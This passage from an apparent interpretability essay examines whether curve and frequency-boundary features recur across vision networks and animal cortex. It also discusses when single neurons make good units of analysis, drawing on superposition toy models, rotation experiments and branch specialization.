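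Schubert and colleagues also looked for the circuit in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, they factorised the weights feeding into high-low frequency detectors and got one factor that looked like fine texture and one that looked like coarse texture, with nearly opposite spatial weights. Outside InceptionV1, they identified the factors only from feature visualizations, but the match in content is still informative, and this is the most direct evidence in early vision that a circuit recurs.

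### Curve features in vision transformers

All these networks are convolutional, so a feature they share might come from that design. Vision transformers are a stronger test because they use attention, which lets each image patch draw on information from any other.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three transformers: ViT-B/16, which learned from labelled images; CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and DINOv2, which learned without labels or captions. The autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest feature activations instead of penalising activity. The researchers labelled 6,600 of the features by hand, 200 for each layer they studied, and found curve features among them.

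They then tested the curve features in the second layer of ViT-B/16 with drawings that had a curve in each patch, at varying angles and curvatures. Each feature responded around one angle, and together the features covered all angles. This result, from a network with a very different design, supports the claim about features but not the claim about single neurons, because the units tested are directions that the autoencoder learned. The researchers and a group of non-experts both rated the transformers' own neurons as less interpretable than the learned features.

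One would also expect an autoencoder's features to cover all angles if the network had a single continuous curve feature, as Fel and colleagues argue for InceptionV1. The result therefore fits ten or twenty separate curve features and one circular feature equally well.

The curves differ too. ViT-B/16 uses patches 16 pixels wide. An arc with a radius of 60 pixels, the size InceptionV1's detectors respond to most strongly, bulges only about half a pixel across such a patch and would look straight, so the drawn curves must have been much tighter.

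The researchers traced how one curve feature in a later layer gets its activation. They estimated the influence of an earlier feature u on a later feature d as

I(u → d) = ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u − u′)

where m is the activation of the curve feature under study and u′ is the typical (median) activation of u. The product estimates how much m would change if u returned to its typical value and acted only through d. For a feature that detects upper-half curves, the strongest influences ran from colour contrasts to lines, from lines to simpler curves, and from lines and simpler curves to the final feature. The researchers found similar circuits in DINOv2 and CLIP and compared all of them to InceptionV1's.

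The order of stages matches, but the method averages each feature over all the patches, which removes the information about where the lines are. In InceptionV1, the best evidence for the algorithm was that the positive weights follow the tangent of the curve. Line features could feed a curve feature in a transformer without this arrangement, so the comparison covers which features the circuit uses but not how they are arranged in space.

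Other early features in the transformers depend on the transformers' design. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners only when they fit inside a single patch. Some features mark a particular row or column of the image, whatever it contains. The researchers compare these to position features in language models.

### Curve cells in macaques

Olah and colleagues noted that biologists believe curve detectors also exist in animal brains, and saw this as reason for optimism about universality.

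The main evidence comes from V4, an area of the visual cortex several stages beyond the primary visual cortex, V1. Around 2000, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor showed macaques drawings of shapes whose outlines combined bulges, dents and corners. They found V4 cells that responded best to a particular curvature at a particular place on the outline, such as a sharp bulge at the lower left. The OpenAI group modelled its drawn-curve tests on experiments like these.

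This shared method makes the results easy to compare, but it also makes them look more alike, because an experimenter who varies only curvature and orientation can find tuning only to those two properties. In a network, researchers can check the result separately against photographs and the weights. This is harder in an animal, because a physiologist can record from a cell for only a limited time and usually doesn't know its inputs.

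V4 cells and network units may also respond to different things. A cup-shaped contour can be the bottom of a disc or a dent in the top of a heart. A V4 cell tuned to bulges at the bottom of a shape responds to the disc but not to the dent. InceptionV1's curve detectors tolerate changes in colour and fill, so they would probably respond to both.

Combing has a possible counterpart in V4. A team optimised images to excite a macaque V4 cell, much as feature visualization does for an artificial neuron, and found that a circle with lines sticking outwards was among the most effective. The OpenAI group called this weak evidence. It concerns one cell, and a circle with rays could also excite a cell that prefers stars or flowers.

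### Frequency boundaries in mouse cortex

High-low frequency detectors have a closer and better-tested counterpart in mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used a procedure that resembles feature visualization but ends with a test on living cells:

1. They showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs and recorded the activity of thousands of V1 cells with a microscope.
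2. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each cell's response to any image. Across 33,714 cells from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, after correction for noise.
3. For each cell, they optimised an image to produce the highest predicted response, then generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of that response.
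4. The next day, they showed the images to the same cells. The varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image.

The 20 images showed which changes have little effect on a cell's response, as well as what the cell responds to most strongly. In many cells, one part of the receptive field needed a fixed pattern, while the other could contain any portion of a certain texture. Images with this two-part structure produced 86% of the response to the original 20, but images that filled the whole receptive field with texture produced only 31%.

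Of the cells, 76.5% preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. To find out whether this makes them sensitive to boundaries, Ding and colleagues filled the bird and the background in photographs of birds with different striped patterns, keeping the bird's outline. According to the predictive networks, 99.1% of 1,200 cells would respond most to an image containing a boundary. The two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of the cells, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Simulated simple and complex cells mostly preferred uniform stripes.

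Andreas Tolias, one of the study's authors, says in a University of Göttingen press release that classic simple and complex cells respond to edges in brightness. The two-part cells, he says, respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, which help to separate an object from its background. The OpenAI group attributed much the same role to its high-low frequency detectors.

The mouse cells are more selective than InceptionV1's detectors, which seem to respond to most fine textures on one side and most coarse ones on the other. Replacing the mouse cells' fixed pattern with pieces of random photographs cut their response to 55%, and swapping in another cell's preferred texture cut it to 74%. Many of the mouse cells are also sensitive to orientation.

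Ding and colleagues used a convolutional network to study the mice, so some of their findings may reflect how such networks behave rather than how mouse brains do. They reduced this risk by testing the optimised images on live cells and by repeating the synthesis with a different network design, which gave similar images. The percentages for boundaries depend more on the model because they come from predicted responses to the striped birds.

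The study also includes a separate dataset that combines recordings with a map of the connections between cells. In that dataset, cells tended to tolerate more variation than the cells that provide their input. This agrees with Hubel and Wiesel's scheme for complex cells and with the unions over cases in InceptionV1, but it does not show that the mouse cells combine a fine-texture signal with a coarse-texture signal, as the network's detectors do.

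### A population more like a retina

Even when single units match, whole populations may not. Dyballa, Hoseini and colleagues, in *Deep artificial neural networks*, compared populations by making a map in which each point is a neuron and nearby neurons respond similarly to similar stimuli. If a population consists of separate types of neuron, the map splits into separate clusters, as it does for the retina. In V1, the map is continuous and has many dimensions, because between any two cells there are others with every intermediate preference.

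Dyballa and colleagues made such maps for AlexNet, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, using ImageNet photographs at randomly shifted positions and averaging each unit's activity over the shifts. The maps split into islands, like the retina's. They suggest this could explain why networks seem to have stopped improving at predicting the responses of cortical cells. The result comes from a short abstract that gives no figures, so readers can't judge how distinct the islands were or which layers produced them. But mouse V1 also looks continuous in Ding and colleagues' data, where cells range gradually from tolerating almost no variation to tolerating a great deal.

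The finding is compatible with the claim that networks and brains share features, because it may largely reflect how many neurons each has for a feature. In the tiling example, the ten idealised curve neurons are 36 degrees apart, and the responses of two neighbours have a cosine similarity of about 0.36 over all orientations. With twenty neurons 18 degrees apart, the similarity rises to about 0.77, and with hundreds it approaches 1. A map that joins neurons with a similarity above 0.5 would show ten islands for the ten neurons and a closed ring for the larger sets, although the underlying feature is the same circle each time.

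A cortex has room for hundreds of versions of a detector, and it needs separate cells for each position in the visual field. A convolutional network needs no extra copies for different positions, but with a few hundred channels per layer it has no room for many near-duplicates. If this explains the difference, the islands should merge in much wider networks. If they don't, the difference has another cause, perhaps the networks' lack of recurrent connections, which Dyballa and colleagues emphasise.

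### What the images explain

Networks and animals might share detectors because they process similar scenes. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding model learned patterns like the receptive fields of V1 cells from photographs, without labels or convolution. Objects have outlines, most of which curve, and spatial frequency changes where different textures meet or where part of a photograph is out of focus. Representing edges, curves and changes of frequency would therefore help any system that has to describe such images compactly or recognise things in them. On this account, the features recur without a shared mechanism, just as lenses evolved separately in the eyes of octopuses and people.

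The networks compared so far can't rule this out, because their training data are too similar in the relevant respects. ImageNet and Places365 contain different subjects, but both consist of photographs that people took with ordinary cameras. Schubert and colleagues say one could imagine a synthetic dataset on which high-low frequency detectors would not arise. Training one network on computer-generated scenes in full focus, and another on the same scenes with blurred backgrounds, would show how much the detectors depend on blur. A mouse's small eye keeps most distances in focus, so its two-part cells probably depend more on differences between textures than on blur.

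Geometry may explain some of the similarity between circuits too. A detector that builds a curve out of short lines has to combine lines that follow the tangent, since no other arrangement makes a curve. Finding that arrangement in a second network would be weak evidence for a deeper similarity. Details that the task leaves open, such as combing, the weak echoes in conv2d2 and mixed3a, or the inhibition from curves of the opposite orientation, are more informative. Nobody has yet compared these systematically across networks.

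Photographs contain curves at every angle, but their statistics cannot explain why a network represents a curve along the axis of a single neuron, such as channel 379, rather than along a direction halfway between two channels. The cause must be in the network itself, and the ReLU is the obvious candidate.

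## When single neurons make good units of analysis

The case for interpreting early vision one neuron at a time rests on three claims:

1. The ReLU acts on each channel separately, so the channel axes differ from all other directions in activation space.
2. Training therefore has a reason to line features up with those axes, though nothing forces it to.
3. Early vision meets the conditions under which features do line up.

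The claim about the ReLU is simple arithmetic, but the claim about early vision depends on the number of useful features, which is hard to count.

### Positions and channels

A convolutional layer has two sets of axes, positions and channels, and the phrase "spatial basis" blurs them together.

Convolution makes individual positions natural units of analysis. A channel's value at one position depends only on the patch around it, and shifting the image shifts the channel's whole activation map. If the 784 positions of mixed3b were replaced with 784 mixtures of positions, the layer would generally no longer be a convolution.

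Convolution doesn't determine how patterns are assigned to channels. If two filters are replaced with their sum and difference, the results are still ordinary filters of the same size, and a later layer can recover the originals by adding and subtracting again. Weight sharing explains why 3b:379 responds to the same pattern everywhere in the image, but not why that pattern is represented by channel 379 rather than by a mixture of channels 379 and 380.

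### What the ReLU changes

Without a ReLU between layers, no direction in activation space is special. Suppose one layer computes h = Wx and the next computes y = Vh. For any rotation Q, whose inverse is Qᵀ, we can replace W with QW and V with VQᵀ. The output is still VQᵀQWx = VWx, but each neuron's activation is now a weighted sum of the old ones. Both versions have the same error on every image and the same sum of squared weights, so neither the error nor a penalty on squared weights can distinguish them during training.

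Now put a ReLU after the first layer. Two features, a and b, are never negative, and each has its own neuron, so the ReLU leaves them alone. After a rotation by 45 degrees the neurons hold (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2 instead:

| Features (a, b) | Rotated neurons | After the ReLU | Rotated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) | (1, 1) |
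| (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 1) | (−0.35, 1.06) | (0, 1.06) | (0.75, 0.75) |

Whenever b is larger than a, the ReLU sets a − b to zero, and both values are recovered as their average. No later layer can recover b. The only changes of axes that are always compatible with the ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron by a positive constant, which its outgoing weights can undo.

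In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes of this kind a privileged basis. Convolutional layers have one, and max pooling also singles out the channel axes because it takes the largest value separately for each channel. Transformer layers that apply an activation function have a privileged basis too, but the transformer's residual stream, the running sum that all its layers add to, does not.

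A network can avoid the ReLU's effect by adding a constant before it. In the example, adding 0.71 to both rotated neurons keeps them from going negative as long as a and b stay between 0 and 1, and the next layer can subtract the constant again. The ReLU then changes nothing, so the layer is linear. Elhage and colleagues saw their small models do this when the ReLU was not useful for the task. The ReLU therefore privileges the channel axes only to the extent that the network uses it to set negative values to zero. Curve detectors clearly use it this way, since they output zero for most patches.

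The privilege also applies only to how a layer computes its activations, and not to how the next layer reads them.

### Why features can still share neurons

Elhage and colleagues built a very small network to find out when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. It squeezes a list of features x into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Training reduces the squared error between x and x′, with each feature's error multiplied by an importance that the researchers choose.

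Three features in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart, like the corners of a triangle. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −½. With b = 0, the rebuilt value of the first feature is ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), and the others follow the same pattern:

| Input | Before the ReLU | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
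| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the ReLU removes the spurious negative signals in the other two. When two are active, the network recovers each at half its value, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features coincide. The alternative is to give two features perpendicular directions and drop the third, replacing it with its average value. If each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the expected squared errors are 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle and p − p² for the alternative:

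| Chance that each feature is active | Triangle | Two features kept, one dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 33.3% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.090 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

The two arrangements perform equally well at a frequency of one third. One is better below that frequency and the other above it, so a small change in frequency can abruptly change which is better. Elhage and colleagues found such jumps in trained models whose features took any value between 0 and 1. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the model represented only the two most important features when all were frequent. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

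A feature that matters little may be better left out. If the third feature matters only a tenth as much as the others and each is active 10% of the time, storing all three as a triangle gives a weighted error of 0.012, while dropping the third gives 0.009. If each is active only 1% of the time, collisions are so rare that storing the third feature gives the lower error.

The more features there are per neuron, the more pressure there is for features to share neurons. If features outnumber neurons, they cannot all have neurons of their own, even if the ReLU favours that arrangement. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes superposition as the regime with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of active features. With 1,000 features and at most five active at once, there are more than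 8 trillion combinations.

The triangle doesn't show whether features align with neurons, because the two numbers in h don't pass through a ReLU and rotating the triangle wouldn't change the model's output. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. Many neurons then stored a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons stored several, and some models contained both kinds. These results show that a privileged basis allows features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

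The hidden ReLU was of little use in that model, so the researchers also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, one for each sign, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. Given 100 sufficiently rare features, the 40 neurons represented more than 40 of them, with some error. The neurons for the most important features still tended to represent only one feature each.

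Many of the shared neurons had one large weight from a main feature and small weights from others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker ones came from a mixture of features. The same could be true of 3b:379, although curves that the labeller missed would produce the same pattern.

The absolute-value networks also contained a neuron that stored feature a with a weight of 2 and feature b with a weight of ½. The output layer reversed this, with weights of ½ for a and 2 for b. When a is 1, the neuron is at 2, which gives the correct 1 for a and a false 4 for b. When b is 1, the false signal for a is only ¼. Another neuron cancels the larger interference by strongly inhibiting b's output whenever a is active. Someone reading that negative weight might wrongly conclude that a is evidence against b. Hamblin and colleagues raised the same concern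 about negative weights in the curve circuit.

Which features share a neuron depends on which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their models tended to represent features that occur together in perpendicular directions, and features that rarely occur together in directions that interfere with each other. InceptionV1 fits this pattern, since it stores its car feature across neurons that detect dogs.

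The toy model's main limitation is that its makers chose the features, their frequencies and their importance. Elhage and colleagues expect the distinction between pure and mixed neurons to carry over to real networks, but they are much less sure that the geometric shapes will.

### Does early vision favour alignment?

There are four reasons to expect neurons in the early layers of vision networks to each represent a single feature. Their receptive fields are small, so fewer patterns fit into them. Weights are shared across positions, so a network needs one curve detector per orientation rather than a separate set for each of mixed3b's 784 positions. There are far fewer useful local patterns than kinds of objects and parts in photographs. The useful patterns also occur constantly, whereas a feature for one breed of dog is inactive in most images.

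The argument from weight sharing seems solid. Without it, mixed3b would need 376,320 separate sets of weights to do what 480 do now.

The argument from frequent use is weaker than it sounds. *Curve Detectors* reports that these neurons fire at only about 10% of positions, which is rare enough in the three-feature example for the triangle arrangement to be clearly better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent features may need cleaner directions, but the problem arises only when more than one feature is frequent. If 480 features were each active 10% of the time, about 48 would be active at once. With randomly chosen directions in 480 dimensions, the interference on any one feature would be around √(48/480) = 0.32 of a full activation. If each were active 1% of the time, it would be about 0.1. So sharing causes substantial interference in early vision only if many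 of its features, not just the curves, are active at most positions.

The claim that there are few useful patterns is already doubtful in conv2d1, where channel 44 mixes several features. A rough count shows how this can happen. Complex Gabors of two widths, brightness gradients and three colour contrasts, each at twelve angles, make 72 features, but the layer has only 64 channels. A small receptive field reduces the number of patterns, but early layers also have few channels.

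The bottleneck before mixed3b's 5×5 filters supports this reading. Its 32 channels have a ReLU, process the same photographs and sit in the same part of the network as the curve detectors, but they are often polysemantic. The obvious difference is that these 32 channels have to carry all the input to the next 96. The number of features per neuron therefore explains the contrast better than the ReLU or depth does.

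An experiment on AlexNet suggests the same thing. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) removed the network's fully connected layers and tripled the width of its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels. Accuracy hardly changed, but many more distinct concepts had a matching neuron. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number of matched concepts. Perhaps more concepts wouldn't have helped with the task, or perhaps the network couldn't separate any more.

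Zhou and colleagues also found that batch normalisation seemed to reduce the number of interpretable neurons considerably, although accuracy stayed about the same. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, but this is a guess, since the technique rescales each channel separately and the ReLU still follows. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation, so it may be unusually well suited to studying single neurons, and the early layers of later networks may not be as interpretable.

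Ratings by people seem to contradict the idea that early layers are tidier. For the AlexNet trained on scenes, Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as interpretable if people agreed with a short description of its top image patches. The shares by layer were:

| Layer | Interpretable neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64% |
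| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76% |

The share rises with depth after the second layer. I would not read this as evidence that conv5 has purer neurons than conv1, because raters can agree on the word "lamp" more easily than on a description of a blurry green-to-purple transition. The raters also judged only the strongest responses, which hide mixtures of features. Still, the table shows that the claim "early layers are interpretable" applies to people who study edges and curves professionally, with tools made for the purpose.

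### Branches as groups of axes

InceptionV1's mixed layers divide their channels into branches, and each 3×3 or 5×5 branch has its own bottleneck. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found that features of one kind tend to gather in one branch. All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, including those for double curves, circles and spirals, are in the 5×5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 channels. The odds of that happening by chance are below 1 in 10²⁰. In mixed3a, all nine neurons that separate black-and-white from colour are in the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of 256 channels.

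*Branch Specialization* proposes that a feedback loop groups curve detectors in one branch. If a branch's bottleneck happens to pass on lines and small curves, the filters after it can easily build larger curves, and training then favours a bottleneck that passes on more lines and curves. The article argues that the grouping doesn't arise simply because larger filters suit curves better, since the neighbouring layer, mixed3a, has similar features at the same scale, but its 5×5 branch has colour detectors and no curves.

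Branches may only accentuate a division that exists without them. The first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1 have no branches, but the group found that the main pattern in the weights between them was that colour units and black-and-white units connect to different neurons. AlexNet splits its first layers into two branches, one with black-and-white Gabors and the other with colour detectors. The same division reappears when researchers retrain the network or train it on scenes.

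Branch specialization is evidence that groups of channels are meaningful units, more than that single neurons are. If one rotated the 96 channels of the 5×5 branch among themselves, all the curve features would still be in that branch, but no single channel would be a curve detector. The boundaries between branches aren't strict either, as Gorton's autoencoder for the whole layer showed.

The pattern seems to continue in later layers. *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) reports examples from layers mixed4a to mixed4e of specialization in the 5×5 branches and in one 1×1 branch, with similar features in branches of the same filter size across layers. Neurons in these layers are more often polysemantic, so the result suggests that a branch can specialize even where its individual neurons don't. However, the evidence is a set of selected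 examples rather than a count of all features.

### Random directions and rotated axes

If the axes are special, neurons should be easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no such difference. They collected the held-out images that most activated a chosen neuron, then did the same for a random direction, scoring each image by the weighted sum of all the activations in the layer. In a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, the images within each set seemed to have something in common, such as a round stroke in the same place. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in individual units.

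Bau and colleagues tested the same idea by applying a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and running Network Dissection on the result. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on versions of AlexNet trained on Places365 and on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both.

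Rotation did not make the activations less useful. Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the upper ones, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones, reaching accuracies of 51.9% and 51.7%. The rotation came after the ReLU, so no information was lost, and the new upper layers learned to use the mixed activations. A network's accuracy therefore does not indicate whether its neurons are interpretable.

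The two findings seem to conflict, but they describe different parts of the activation range. Consider a direction that computes 0.8A + 0.6B, where neuron A responds to dogs and neuron B to cars. Out of a million photographs, 10,000 activate A and a different 10,000 activate B, with exponentially distributed strengths that average 1:

| Output above | Dog photographs | Car photographs | Share that are dogs |
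|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,865 | 1,889 | 60% |
| 3 | 235 | 67 | 78% |
| 6 | about 5.5 | about 0.5 | 92% |

A person who looks at the top six photographs will probably see six dogs, or five dogs and a car, and call this a dog direction. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of responses, here 5,000 photographs, and about 40% of those are cars. The slightly larger weight on A dominates the extremes because exponential tails amplify small differences. Zhou and colleagues show real cases of this, such as a rotated unit for heads whose top images look highly consistent but which matches heads less well across the whole dataset.

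On this reading, the random directions tested in 2013 looked meaningful because the method showed only the images that activated them most. The 80% drop is better evidence, but Network Dissection can only find concepts in its vocabulary, and the result comes from one layer near the top of one kind of network. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a formula for how far a score like the IoU can differ from its true value when the test set is small. With 1,000 independent examples in which the neuron fires, the concept is present, or both, and a list of 1,197 concepts, the margin is about 0.07 at 95% confidence, which is wider than the 0.04 threshold for a label. The formula covers the worst case, so actual errors are probably smaller. They would also affect the original and rotated units alike, so they cast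 more doubt on individual labels near the threshold than on the comparison between the two sets of units.

The rotation test also compares neurons only with random directions. Neurons can do much better than random directions and still be worse than directions found by searching.

### Neurons against learned directions

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares how interpretable raw neurons and sparse autoencoder features are in transformers. For each layer, the researchers drew 640 displays at random from the neurons and the features, without telling the raters which was which. The raters scored each display 1 for interpretable, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for not interpretable. Because people who work on interpretability might recognise the features, 16 people from outside the field also rated them. The autoencoder features scored well above the neurons at every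 layer. Scores were generally higher in early and late layers than in the middle ones, where some features represented things like the gap between two objects.

The same study also measured how much of the network's behaviour a limited number of units can account for. The researchers kept only the most influential units in each layer, set the others to typical values, and checked how much of the score for the target category survived, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

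| Network | Circuits of neurons | Circuits of learned features |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

This result is the stronger one because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about pictures. But it may be weak evidence about convolutional networks. The autoencoders worked on the residual stream, and if the raw neurons are coordinates of that stream, there was no reason to expect features to line up with them. The comparison would then only confirm that neurons are poor units where the basis is not privileged. A fair test of early vision would have the same raters judge InceptionV1's channels and Gorton's features, and would run the same circuit measurement on both.

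Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a 2023 study with human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger vision models were no easier to interpret. The widened AlexNet did have more interpretable neurons, but that experiment kept the task the same, so there were more neurons for a similar set of features. Larger models usually also learn more features, and if the number of features grows along with the number of neurons, the pressure for features to share neurons stays the same.

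### Superposition and fragile responses

In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues also reported that they could make AlexNet misclassify a photograph with changes that people could hardly see. Many of these adversarial examples fooled networks trained on different images too.

Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition contributes to this vulnerability. With the three features at 120 degrees, the rebuilt value of the first feature is x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ when that is positive. If each feature had its own dimension, only x₁ would affect this output, and an input change of length r could produce a squared change of at most r². In the triangle, an attacker can alter the output through all three inputs at once, so the largest squared change is (1 + ¼ + ¼)r² = 1.5r². The factor of 1.5 equals the number of features per dimension, 3/2. In their trained toy models, vulnerability to such attacks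 more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

Adversarial examples also have a good explanation that doesn't involve superposition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that the main cause is that networks behave too linearly. A first-layer filter of InceptionV1 has 147 weights. If they all have size 1, changing every input value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the filter's sum by 1.47, although no single pixel changes noticeably. Goodfellow and colleagues say linearity also explains why the same examples fool different networks. Superposition could predict that too, if networks arrange their features in similar ways because the same features tend to occur together, so the transfer between networks doesn't settle which explanation is right. Elhage and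 colleagues are themselves unsure how much superposition matters in practice.

The two explanations might make different predictions in early vision, where barely visible changes to a drawing can also make a unit's output jump. One could train a version of InceptionV1 with conv2d1 widened from 64 to 256 channels and repeat the drawn-curve tests. If interference between features causes the jumps, widening the layer should reduce the interference and make the responses smoother. If the jumps come from many small changes adding up, the extra channels should not help, and the additional inputs to the next layer might make the jumps worse.
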